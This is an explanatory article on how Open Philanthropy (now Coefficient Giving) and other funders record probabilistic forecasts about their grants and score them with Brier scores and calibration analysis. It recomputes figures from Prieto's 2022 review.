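# Scoring philanthropic grantmakers' forecasts of their own grants' outcomes

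## What is a grant forecast, and how is it scored?

A grant forecast is a dated statement about what will follow from a grant, with a probability attached. The funder writes it down before anyone can know the outcome. For example, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff working in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 1, 2018. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) lists this forecast with several others, including an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew a certain grant and a 20% chance that at least one human challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine would take place by July 2022.

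The grant investigator, the staff member who examines a possible grant, recommends it and then stays the funder's contact with the grantee, usually writes the forecast. Once the date has passed, the investigator resolves the forecast, which means deciding whether the stated event happened. The forecast needs a numerical probability because "seems likely" can mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. It needs a date because without one it could never turn out false, since the event might still happen later. The event also has to be clear, and some are not. Prieto's list includes a 70% chance that a project would identify about 100 "geographically diverse" advocates and groups, and two honest people could disagree about whether the project had done so.

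Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, pointed out that philanthropy has no single measure of success comparable to profit, and no mechanism that pushes money towards the funders who use it best. A grant to a policy institute may do great good or none, and the funder may never learn which. The funder can still learn whether the things it expected of the grantee happened, and whether they happened about as often as it expected. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's early work on forecasting, gave this as one reason for the practice in an internal document that Prieto summarises. Another was that people easily forget what they expected of a grantee unless they wrote it down. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that was also trying out forecasts, wanted to record the implicit predictions behind its decisions so that it could check them later.

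### The funders

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, give over $4 billion to causes including malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and AI safety. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

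GiveWell looks for the global health programmes that do the most good per dollar, recommends them to donors and publishes forecasts on its grant pages. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed a total of $4.5 billion to its recommendations for 2026 through 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). GiveWell will itself grant the part meant for its expanded malaria work.

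The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller. It was part of EA Funds, a group of funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with given resources. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it made more than 820 grants from 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, and in later years it mostly funded work on AI risk. Its managers decided in 2026 to close it, and the Transformative AI Fund funds much of the same work.

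GiveWell relies heavily on measured evidence and cost-effectiveness estimates. The other two have done more judgment-based funding, choosing grants mainly by the informed opinion of staff and advisers. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's decisions depended crucially on "uncertain, subjective judgments", including judgments about what its grantees could do.

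Funders who practice hits-based giving accept that most of their grants may fail, because they expect a few very large successes to produce most of the value. In 2016, Open Philanthropy said it was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates the reasoning with two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. The funder considers these two grants equally promising.

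A reputation-based bet is a grant made mainly because the funder or its advisers trust the person or team receiving it. Donors to a fund can make a similar bet on the people who run it. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed it instead of handing its name to a new team partly because its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

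### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an investigator gives fifty events a 70% chance each, about 35 should happen. If only 25 do, the investigator is overconfident, which means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the observed frequencies justify. An investigator is also overconfident if events given a 5% chance happen a quarter of the time. Muehlhauser reported that most people without training are overconfident, and that statements they make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time.

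A single outcome can't show whether someone is calibrated. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) gives the example of a person who put a 5% chance on the United States winning the most Olympic medals, which it then did. The forecast may still have been right, since events with a 5% chance happen five times in a hundred. Ten forecasts are also very few, because a perfectly calibrated investigator who makes ten independent forecasts at 70% will usually see between five and nine come true.

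A forecaster who expects about half of all forecast events to happen (a base rate of about one half) can answer "50%" to every question and come out well calibrated. Muehlhauser objected that this strategy is not very informative. A funder choosing between two applicants learns nothing from an adviser who gives both a 50% chance.

### The Brier score

The usual remedy is a score that depends on calibration and on informativeness together. Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, published the best-known one in 1950. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

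Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Five invented forecasts about one grantee illustrate the calculation.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in two more countries by June | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
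| Two new researchers by March | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Main report out by December | 90% | No | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| A ministry adopts the proposal by December | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Funder renews the grant next year | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

The squared differences add up to 1.19, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.238. The late report accounts for about two thirds of that score. Squaring the differences penalizes confident misses heavily. If the investigator had said 70% for the report instead of 90%, the score would have been 0.174.

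An investigator always gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Shading it towards the middle makes the expected score worse, as does exaggerating it. If they believe an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating either 50% or 90% gives 0.25. Statisticians call this property strict propriety, and Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, treats it as central to the score's purpose.

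### Splitting the score in three

Suppose two investigators, Ada and Ben, forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. Ada says 50% every time. Ben says 80% for 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated. Ada's Brier score is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.16, and the whole difference comes from Ben's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

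The meteorologist A. H. Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these two qualities, a result that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) restates. With b for the base rate:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution score + b(1 − b)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability happened. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. It is 0 if the events given 80% happen exactly as often as the events given 20%, and it can rise as high as b(1 − b). It has a minus sign because higher resolution is better. The last term, b(1 − b), depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts them. Weather researchers call the first and last terms reliability and uncertainty, as Hebling Vieira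 (2026) does in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the full derivation of the formula, which takes a few lines of algebra. Take all the forecasts that share one stated probability p, and let q be the share of them that came true. The forecasts that came true miss by 1 − p and the rest miss by p, so the average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over all the forecasts, the first term is the miscalibration, and the second is b(1 − b) minus the resolution score, which is the average of (q − b)².

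A third investigator, Cora, sorts the events exactly as Ben does but says 95% where Ben says 80%, and 5% where Ben says 20%.

| Investigator | Says | Miscalibration | Resolution score | b(1 − b) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% always | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cora | 95% or 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

Cora is overconfident, but her Brier score is still clearly better than Ada's. A good Brier score therefore doesn't prove good calibration, though Hoessly finds that treating it as proof is common in medical research. Cora could improve just by saying 80% instead of 95%, while Ada would have to learn something about the grantees.

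Forecasters rarely use only a few distinct probabilities, so Open Philanthropy sorts forecasts into bins ten percentage points wide and treats each bin as one group. Because a bin can mix different forecasts, such as 71% and 79%, the three terms add up only approximately to the Brier score.

### What to compare a score with

A forecaster who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens, because the error on every question is one half, and one half squared is 0.25. Prieto adds the condition that the events happen half the time, but this isn't necessary. The base rate does affect how hard it is to beat 0.25.

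Someone who forecasts the base rate, b, every time scores b(1 − b), which is again 0.25 when the base rate is 50% and 0.09 when it is 10%. This requires knowing how often such events happen, but nothing about any particular grant. An investigator who scores 0.12 on events with a 10% base rate has done worse than this simple rule, while one who scores 0.20 on events with a 50% base rate has beaten it. In the five-forecast example, the base rate was 60%, so forecasting 60% every time would have scored 0.24, barely worse than the investigator's 0.238. The comparison is slightly unfair to the investigator, because nobody knows the exact base rate until the forecasts have resolved.

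For the same reason, scores on different sets of questions can't be compared directly. Hoessly calculates that misjudging a probability by ten percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.01. If the true probability rises from 10% to 20%, the expected score worsens by 0.07, even if the forecaster reports the new probability correctly. A modest change in the questions can therefore affect scores more than a real difference in skill.

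Adjusting for the base rate does not make scores on different sets of questions comparable. Two sets can both have a base rate of 50% even if one consists of coin tosses and the other of events that are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. The best possible forecaster expects a score of 0.25 on the coin tosses, but less than 0.05 on the other set if every event in it has a true chance of either 95% or 5%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in forecasting tournaments, considers rescaling scores by the base rate and concludes that no fair comparison exists between sets of events with different observed frequencies.

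Luck also affects scores. Hoessly simulated a forecaster who always states the true probability, on 300 independent questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The typical score was 0.167, but 95% of the runs scored between 0.144 and 0.190, and the range would be wider with fewer questions. It would also be wider if the forecasts were correlated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who bets on one winner of a presidential election, fits every other political forecast to that guess, and so scores either very well or very badly. Several forecasts about one grant can be correlated in the same way, since a grantee who fails to hire anyone will probably also publish late and open no new offices.

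Forecasting tournaments can largely adjust for question difficulty because many people answer the same questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the crowd's Brier score on each question from each person's, so forecasters aren't penalized for answering hard questions. The crowd's forecast is the median of the eleven preceding forecasts by other people. Grant forecasts can seldom be scored this way, because they usually come from one investigator and concern details of a grantee's work that few other people follow.

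## How did Open Philanthropy come to record forecasts, and how does its system work?

Open Philanthropy began recording grant forecasts in early 2016, as an experiment. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, the aim was to "pull out the implicit predictions" behind its decisions and later check their accuracy. An investigator who recommends funding a charity to hire two campaigners already has some belief about whether the charity can hire them and what they will achieve. Writing that belief down as a probability lets colleagues see and question it.

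### The first forecasts

One of the first published forecasts concerned a grant for research on forecasting. In March 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who had run political forecasting tournaments since the 1980s. Tetlock wanted to turn prominent commentators' vague predictions into numerical ones, in a project called the Alpha Pundit Challenge. Open Philanthropy's public page about the grant, *University of Pennsylvania*, gives a 50% chance that this project or a similar one would convert at least five more predictions by December 31, 2016.

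The funder also wrote that it had no settled expectations for the grant and would be happy with many different outcomes. Its example of a very good outcome was a shift towards people routinely comparing policy claims with the best available forecasts. It thought the grant was very unlikely to cause this directly, but gave no probability. Its only numerical forecast was about an early milestone that was easy to check but only loosely connected to the reason for the grant.

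Open Philanthropy's staff also asked Tetlock how to improve their own forecasting. In *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), he suggests breaking long-term expectations into clusters of questions about what the funder would see first if those expectations were right. Staff could get quick feedback by practising on questions that resolve within six months, including some that resolve within one month. The funder could also hire an outside generalist as a benchmark. Specialists who couldn't beat that person in their own fields would have a lot of room to improve. Tetlock particularly recommended combining several people's judgments, because an average is less noisy than a single opinion.

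The later system recorded one forecast per question instead of pooling judgments in this way, as Prieto noted in the workshop slides *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022). Prieto saw several problems with involving outsiders: the funder would have to share confidential information, the outsiders would lack background knowledge, and they might annoy grantees by pressing them for results.

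In April 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $550,000 over two years for a charity that campaigns for better treatment of chickens. The grant write-up, *Compassion in World Farming USA*, gives a 50% chance that the charity would persuade at least one major poultry company to adopt a "meaningful" welfare policy for chickens raised for meat, and a 75% chance that it would play "a major role" in securing five or more new corporate pledges to go cage-free. Neither forecast has a deadline. The second would be hard to resolve even with one, because Open Philanthropy had already heard conflicting reports about the charity's role in some earlier victories.

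The practice was also inconsistent. Open Philanthropy's page about a 2016 grant to Global Animal Partnership, which runs a welfare rating scheme for farms, was equally detailed but included no numerical forecasts.

In October 2016 Muehlhauser acknowledged that the funder encouraged forecasts but did not put much effort into making them measurable later. Staff also kept some of them private. Muehlhauser planned to try sessions with an experienced "forecast facilitator", who would help staff produce informative forecasts about their own work. The funder encouraged staff to take part in prediction markets and public forecasting tournaments. It also commissioned a calibration training app for staff and later released it to the public.

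A short calibration course had impressed Muehlhauser. Two other participants were grossly overconfident at the start but perfectly calibrated on the final set of questions. Such courses can work quickly because participants learn the answers immediately, whereas an investigator may wait two years to learn whether a grant forecast came true.

### From the write-up to the dashboard

Prieto describes the regular procedure the funder had by 2022. To recommend a grant, an investigator submits an internal write-up containing the case for it, any reservations and the practical details. The write-up has an optional section for forecasts, with a suggestion to look through the rest for expectations or worries that could become forecasts. The investigator enters the forecasts in a table in a Google document. Prieto's slides give three example forecasts about the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford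 research centre whose workshop Prieto was addressing.

| Confidence | Forecast | By | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | The institute will hire at least two postdocs | July 1, 2022 | | |
| 60% | It will publish at least three peer-reviewed papers about population ethics | July 1, 2022 | | |
| 40% | It will run a workshop on forecasting existential risk | July 1, 2022 | True | "I'm here!" |

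The last two columns stay empty until the investigator resolves the forecast. Investigators can also forecast a range, for example that a number will fall between two limits with 80% confidence. Write-ups contain three to eight forecasts, and larger grants tend to have more. Most forecasts take seconds or minutes to produce.

Once the funder approves the grant, staff copy the forecasts into Salesforce, a commercial database. Staff do the copying because investigators have little time and, according to the slides, the funder can't force them to switch to another app. Forecasts about rejected applications normally don't reach the database, so no one can use it to check whether investigators were too pessimistic about projects they turned down.

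If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator usually resolves the forecasts while preparing the new write-up, because they are then finding out how the first grant went. Otherwise, the funder asks the investigator to resolve them after they come due. A forecast due six months into a two-year grant may therefore be resolved more than a year after its due date.

The investigator marks each forecast "True", "False" or "Not Assessed". "Not Assessed" covers forecasts that were too vague to resolve or too laborious to check, conditional forecasts whose condition was never met, and forecasts about grants that fell through. The database's managers can occasionally resolve a forecast themselves, but most forecasts concern details that only the investigator knows or can ask the grantee about.

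In March 2022, 57 of the 2,850 forecasts in the database had no end date, and staff were working with investigators to add reasonable ones. Adding end dates makes these forecasts usable, but the investigators may already know how the grants are going when they choose the dates.

The database produces a calibration dashboard for each investigator and each team working in the same area. For each bin of forecasts, the dashboard compares the average stated probability with the share that came true. It also shows a 90% credible interval, the range with a 90% chance of containing the investigator's true success rate, given the results so far.

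Prieto calculates such intervals for the whole organization by first treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After T true and F false forecasts, the possible rates follow a Beta(T + 1, F + 1) distribution. If an investigator makes eight forecasts at 70% and five come true, the interval runs from about 35% to 83%, so the investigator might be badly overconfident or somewhat underconfident. If 50 out of 80 came true, it would run from about 53% to 71%, which still just includes 70%. An investigator who wrote eight forecasts per grant, spread evenly over ten bins, would need 100 grants to put 80 in each bin. The team dashboards collect enough forecasts to be useful sooner, but they can hide differences between colleagues.

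The dashboards did not yet include Brier scores in 2022, though Prieto hoped to add them. Investigators could therefore see their calibration but not how well they separated likely events from unlikely ones.

### The four reasons

Muehlhauser's internal document, as Prieto summarises it, gives four reasons for making and checking forecasts. The first is that doing so may make people more accurate, which should eventually lead to better grants. Muehlhauser cited only "some evidence" for this. The 2016 post describes a study by Chang and colleagues in which an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved accuracy, but the participants were competing in a forecasting tournament, and the study tested the effect of training, not of recording forecasts. According to Prieto's slides, accuracy at Open Philanthropy did not seem to be improving over time.

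The second reason is clearer communication between investigators and the people who decide on grants. If an investigator gives a key milestone a 55% chance, a senior colleague can ask whether the grant is worth making even if the milestone is missed.

Forecasts also help compare a grantee's results with what the funder expected at the start. A missed target calls for an explanation if the investigator gave it a 90% chance, but is not very disappointing if the investigator gave it 30%. In a post about the questions it asks before making a grant, Open Philanthropy said it used forecasts to update its expectations when deciding whether to renew grants.

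The fourth reason is accountability, because the funder can check its forecasts even where it can't measure a grant's impact. The slides call this a "silver standard".

Different questions suit these purposes. Staff who want to improve their accuracy need many forecasts that resolve quickly. The funder needs forecasts about the few results that matter most to judge a grantee, even if those results take years.

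### What investigators forecast

The seven sample forecasts that Prieto published fall into four types.

| Type | Example | Who or what can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the grantee | 60% that the grantee will hire analysts and other support staff within three months, and two or three senior associates and a communications person within six to nine months | The grantee |
| Events in the world | 20% that at least one human challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine will take place by July 1, 2022 | Public records |
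| The funder's own later decisions | 80% that the funder will want to renew the grant | The funder |
| Opinions of trusted experts | 75% that an expert the funder trusts will think the grantee's work is "very good" after two years | The expert |

Four of the seven forecasts concern the grantee's outputs, including the hiring example. That forecast requires the grantee to hire the support staff, the senior associates and the communications person. If these three events were independent and each had an 84% chance, the chance of all three would be about 59%. Read strictly, the forecast is false whether the grantee hires nobody or fills every post except the communications job.

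Events in the world are often closer to what the funder ultimately cares about, but the grantee may have little influence over them. Some forecasts combine such an event with a claim about the grantee's role in it. One of Prieto's examples is that a grantee would "play a lead role" in securing more than 20 new cage-free commitments by the end of 2019. To score that forecast, the investigator has to judge whether the grantee led the work, which is more subjective than counting the commitments.

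A forecast of whether the funder will renew a grant covers its overall satisfaction in a single question. But the funder itself decides whether to renew, and it may lose interest in a good grantee because its priorities have changed. An expert's opinion can capture the quality of research better than a count of papers, but the result depends on which expert the funder asks.

Prieto doesn't report how many of the 2,850 forecasts belong to each type, so the overall accuracy figures could mostly reflect questions about hiring plans and publication dates, or much harder ones.

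### The practice in 2026

Outsiders can no longer follow these forecasts grant by grant. In September 2016 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing detailed write-ups of most grants by default. It later wrote, in a post about the questions it asks before making a grant, that it had stopped including forecasts in its public write-ups but still tracked them internally. New grants appear as entries in a database for each fund, and some entries cover several similar grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*.

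Open Philanthropy continued its internal forecasting. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced a two-person team, Tereick and Prieto, who would run it and also make grants to forecasting projects. The internal work would be "less public", with occasional published findings.

The grantmaking part of that work, the Forecasting Fund, became inactive on March 30, 2026. Its page still says that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers "often make probabilistic predictions" about the outcomes of grants. Someone evidently revised the page after the closure, because it describes the fund's own work in the past tense and the internal forecasting in the present. This is reasonable evidence that the practice continues, but it doesn't show how many grants have forecasts or how many of those forecasts are resolved. It is also unclear who now runs the internal system.

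Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* does not mention forecasts, but it is a guide for potential grantees, so the omission means little. The guide still includes the stages that the 2022 system relied on: the investigator submits a detailed write-up for approval, usually checks in with the grantee during the grant, and investigates again before a renewal. Prieto's 2022 review seems to be the latest published check of the forecasts' accuracy.

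## How accurate were Open Philanthropy's predictions?

Open Philanthropy's forecasts were fairly well calibrated but not very informative. Events happened about as often as investigators expected, but investigators were only modestly good at predicting which ones would happen. This is the main finding of Prieto's 2022 analysis of the forecasts in the funder's database on March 16 of that year.

By then, 1,345 of the 2,850 forecasts had come due. Investigators had marked 382 of them true, 361 false and 115 "Not Assessed". The other 487 were overdue, mainly because investigators usually wait for a renewal before resolving forecasts about an active grant. The accuracy figures therefore cover only the 743 forecasts marked true or false, 55% of those that had come due. These may not be typical of the rest. In most cases, the person who resolved a forecast had also written it.

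### The overall score

The mean Brier score was 0.217. About 51% of the events happened, so someone who stated that base rate every time would have scored 0.250. The investigators' score was 13% better than that. Prieto's slides split it into Murphy's three terms:

0.217 = 0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution score) + 0.250 (the base-rate term)

Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213. Doubling the resolution score would have improved it to 0.180.

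Luck is unlikely to explain why the mean score is below 0.250. If the 743 outcomes were independent, the mean would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.013. Write-ups contain three to eight forecasts, and forecasts about the same grant are probably correlated. But even if every five forecasts counted as one, the margin would be about 0.03, and the upper end of the range would still be just under 0.250.

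The median score was 0.160, which is 0.4 squared, so the typical forecast missed by 40 percentage points, for example by giving a 60% chance to an event that happened. According to the slides, a quarter of the forecasts gave at least 75% to what actually happened, and another quarter were "worse than chance", meaning that they gave it less than 50%. Given the probabilities these investigators stated, about 23% of their forecasts would have been worse than chance even with perfect calibration.

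Scores also varied between the funder's focus areas, such as farm animal welfare and biosecurity. A quarter of the areas Prieto analysed did no better than 0.25. Prieto doesn't name them or report how many forecasts each had. An area with 30 resolved forecasts and an expected score of 0.217 would score above 0.25 by chance about one time in six, so these scores are only weak evidence that some teams forecast worse than others.

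### Recomputing the resolution score

Prieto published the number of true and false forecasts in each of ten bins. A bin includes its upper limit but not its lower one, so a 30% forecast belongs to the 20–30% bin. The last two columns below are calculated from these counts.

| Stated probability | True | False | Total | Share true | Total × (share true − base rate)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 39 | 44 | 11% | 7.06 |
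| 10–20% | 10 | 32 | 42 | 24% | 3.20 |
| 20–30% | 20 | 53 | 73 | 27% | 4.21 |
| 30–40% | 24 | 36 | 60 | 40% | 0.78 |
| 40–50% | 69 | 82 | 151 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 50–60% | 64 | 36 | 100 | 64% | 1.58 |
| 60–70% | 86 | 44 | 130 | 66% | 2.82 |
| 70–80% | 65 | 29 | 94 | 69% | 2.96 |
| 80–90% | 34 | 7 | 41 | 83% | 4.07 |
| 90–100% | 5 | 3 | 8 | 63% | 0.10 |
| All | 382 | 361 | 743 | 51% | 27.28 |

The base rate is 382/743, or 0.514. In the lowest bin, 5 of the 44 events happened, a share of 0.114, which is 0.400 below the base rate. Squaring that gap gives 0.160, and multiplying by the 44 forecasts gives 7.06. Doing the same for the other bins and adding the results gives 27.28 before rounding. Dividing by 743 gives 0.0367, which matches Prieto's 0.037.

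The maximum resolution score at this base rate is 0.25, and the investigators reached about 15% of it. A calibrated forecaster who gave half the events a 69% chance and the other half a 31% chance would have done equally well.

The 135 forecasts at or below 20% or above 80% make up only 18% of all forecasts but account for more than half of the resolution score. The 251 forecasts between 40% and 60% account for less than 8% of the score.

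### Forecasts above 90%

Prieto notes one clear exception to the investigators' good calibration. Events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, so Prieto advises the typical investigator to lower probabilities that feel "almost certain".

This finding rests on eight forecasts, five of which came true. The resulting Beta(6, 4) distribution gives a 90% credible interval of about 35% to 83%. The whole interval lies below 90%, so the eight forecasts provide some evidence of overconfidence. If each event had a 91% chance, three or more of the eight would fail only about 3% of the time. But that calculation treats the events as independent, and the three misses could all have come from one delayed project. Prieto also formed every hypothesis in the analysis after looking at the data, and with ten bins, one is likely to stand out.

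The bin's border also matters, because a forecast of exactly 90% falls in the lower bin, where 34 of 41 events happened. According to the slides, forecasts cluster at round numbers and at 25% and 75%, so many of those 41 were probably exactly 90%. Of the 41, 83% came true (90% credible interval about 71% to 90%), which suggests mild overconfidence at most. Of all 49 forecasts above 80%, 39 came true, or 80% (interval about 68% to 87%).

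The bottom of the table has a larger sample, with 44 forecasts at or below 10%. They averaged about 6%, but five of the events (11%) happened. The interval for that rate runs from about 6% to 22%, so the average forecast lies right at its edge. Investigators may well have underestimated the chances of unlikely events, though five events are still not many.

None of this affects the overall score much. If investigators had said 62.5% for the eight most confident forecasts, the mean Brier score would have improved by only about 0.001.

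### Overconfidence across the whole range

Commenting on Prieto's Effective Altruism Forum post, Charles Dillon objected to the claim that forecasts below 90% were well calibrated. The two lowest and three highest bins all showed weak signs of overconfidence. Each could be due to chance, but Dillon argued that together they were decent evidence of a general bias. Prieto called this a very good point and replied with three checks.

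Prieto sorted all the forecasts into two groups, below and above 50%. Both groups leaned toward overconfidence, but perfect calibration was within the 90% credible intervals. In the published table, 35% of the events given a probability of 50% or less happened, and 68% of those given a higher probability did. The groups are large enough that the intervals extend only about four percentage points either way, so the average overconfidence in each group was probably no more than about four points.

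The second check used an overconfidence measure from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public questions. Open Philanthropy scored 0.175, and scores between 0 and 1 indicate overconfidence. Prieto didn't know how to calculate an uncertainty interval for this score. A contributor to *Why does Metaculus calculate their overconfidence score like this?*, a thread on the prediction market site Manifold, interprets the measure as the fraction of the distance to 50% that a forecaster should have moved every forecast to get the best Brier score. On that reading, investigators should have said 83% instead of 90%, and 17% instead of 10%. These changes would have improved their mean Brier score by only about 0.0015.

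For the third check, Prieto fitted a straight line to the ten points of the calibration curve. The slope would be 1 with perfect calibration and lower with overconfidence, because the observed frequencies would vary less than the stated probabilities. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.772 to 0.996, which Prieto considered stronger evidence of overconfidence than the other two checks.

Prieto's fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it gives the bin with eight forecasts as much weight as the bin with 151. Prieto's interval also seems to come from a line forced through zero. A line fitted to the midpoints of the bins without that constraint has a slope of about 0.71, which is outside that interval.

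Another commenter, Dan Keys, suggested treating each of the 743 forecasts as a separate data point. Doing this with the bin midpoints gives a slope of about 0.84, with a 95% interval from about 0.69 to just under 1. Correlated outcomes would widen the interval. Investigators were therefore probably somewhat overconfident, but perfect calibration is hard to rule out.

Dillon also noted that the errors might not be symmetric, because optimistic investigators could give probabilities that are consistently too high. According to Prieto, only 2% of the forecasts were about bad outcomes, so general optimism should make the average forecast too high. Counting each forecast at the midpoint of its bin gives an average of about 50%. This is perhaps a few points too low, because round numbers sit at the top of their bins. Since 51% of the events happened, any general optimism was probably small, and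 Keys reached a similar conclusion.

Benjamin Stewart wondered whether investigators inflated some forecasts to persuade their colleagues to support a grant. The same comparison rules out frequent, large inflation, which would have raised the average forecast. Inflation could still explain a few of the most confident forecasts.

Prieto also found that calibration varied a lot between the investigators combined in the overall figures, and told them to consult their own results before adjusting their forecasts. Keys explained that an overconfident minority could produce the whole pattern, because overconfident people use extreme probabilities more often. If they made a quarter of all forecasts, they might still have made half of those above 80%. Telling everyone to be less bold would then make the well-calibrated majority's forecasts worse.

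### Comparisons with other forecasters

Prieto compares Open Philanthropy's Brier score of 0.217 with two outside scores. In the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government, first-year participants without training scored 0.21. The original publication reports this as 0.42 because it uses an older form of the Brier score that counts the errors on "yes" and "no" separately. The Metaculus community's average score was 0.150 in May 2022.

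Prieto acknowledges that both comparisons have obvious weaknesses. The tournament asked about world politics, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, while investigators forecast hiring, publications and renewals. Nobody knows which questions were harder.

The scoring also differed. Tournament participants and Metaculus users can revise their forecasts as news arrives, and their scores are averaged over the time a question stays open. A grant investigator makes one forecast, perhaps two years ahead, and never revises it. The Metaculus score also benefits from pooling many people's forecasts.

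The Metaculus figure also varies. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* took a community score of 0.126 from the site's track record page. A reader later tried to reproduce it, using what seemed to be the same period, and got 0.092. The difference between 0.150 and 0.092 is larger than Open Philanthropy's lead over someone who always predicts the base rate.

The gap of 0.007 between the investigators and the untrained tournament participants is within the margin of error, even before considering these problems. It does not show whether professional grantmakers forecast better than amateurs.

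### Forecasts further ahead, and changes over time

Prieto found no clear relationship between time horizon and accuracy, although distant events are usually harder to predict. Of the forecasts, 49% looked two years ahead or less, and only 13% looked four years ahead or more.

The suggested cause is question selection. In the Good Judgment Project, where other people set the questions, forecasts became less accurate as the time to resolution increased. On PredictionBook, a site where users choose what to forecast, scores were better on questions that took longer to resolve. Prieto hypothesizes that people who choose their own questions avoid distant ones unless they look easy. Investigators also choose their own questions, and one might be willing to forecast whether a charity will hire someone within six months, even if it could go either way, but avoid guessing what a new research field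 will look like in five years.

Some long-range forecasts may also involve few uncertain steps. For example, the findings of a grant-funded study are no harder to predict if the study takes three years instead of one.

The sample provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of events far in the future. The funder began recording forecasts in early 2016, so any forecast that looked at least four years ahead and had come due by March 2022 must date from about the first two years. Few forecasts concerned events decades away, and none of those could have come due by then.

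The apparent lack of improvement over the years is weak evidence that investigators weren't learning. The difference in score between the earlier and later halves of the 743 forecasts would have a margin of error of about 0.027, even if the outcomes were independent. If investigators had become 10% more accurate, their score would have improved by only about 0.02, which could easily have gone undetected. The staff and the questions may also have changed over the years.

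### Why was the resolution score low?

Prieto reports Muehlhauser's explanation that investigators spent too little time on each forecast. People can become calibrated by practising and reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but to separate likely events from unlikely ones they have to gather and weigh information about the particular case. Investigators who produce a forecast in seconds or minutes rarely do this in much detail. Prieto also acknowledges in his slides that time pressure sometimes leads to forecasts that are very rough or close to base rates.

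If this is right, investigators would score better if they researched each question for longer, though Prieto was unsure whether that would be worth their time. Software might now do some of the research. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between a team of ten AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters. But that was in a forecasting tournament, and a bot would need access to confidential details to forecast many grant outcomes well.

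A commenter called MaxRa suggested another explanation, that investigators may choose the questions whose answers they are most unsure about. Someone who expects a grantee to open two or three new offices may naturally ask whether it will open at least three, since "at least one" seems too easy and "at least six" seems pointless. MaxRa had noticed this habit in their own forecasting and sometimes rolled a die to pick the number in the question. Picking numbers this way would produce more easy questions and probably a higher resolution score, even though the forecaster knew nothing more about the grantee.

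Prieto thought this might be part of the answer and added that the questions were "maximally uncertain in some absolute sense", because about half the events happened. But a mix of near-certain successes and near-certain failures could have produced the same base rate.

The stated probabilities are better evidence. In the slides, the third quartile of the individual Brier scores is exactly 0.25, so at most a quarter of the forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Outside the 40–50% bin, 178 forecasts (24% of the total) were on the wrong side. At least 60 of the 69 forecasts in the 40–50% bin that came true must therefore have been exactly 50%. A similar number of those that didn't come true probably were too. Investigators thus seem to have given a probability of 50% to more than 100 of the 743 events.

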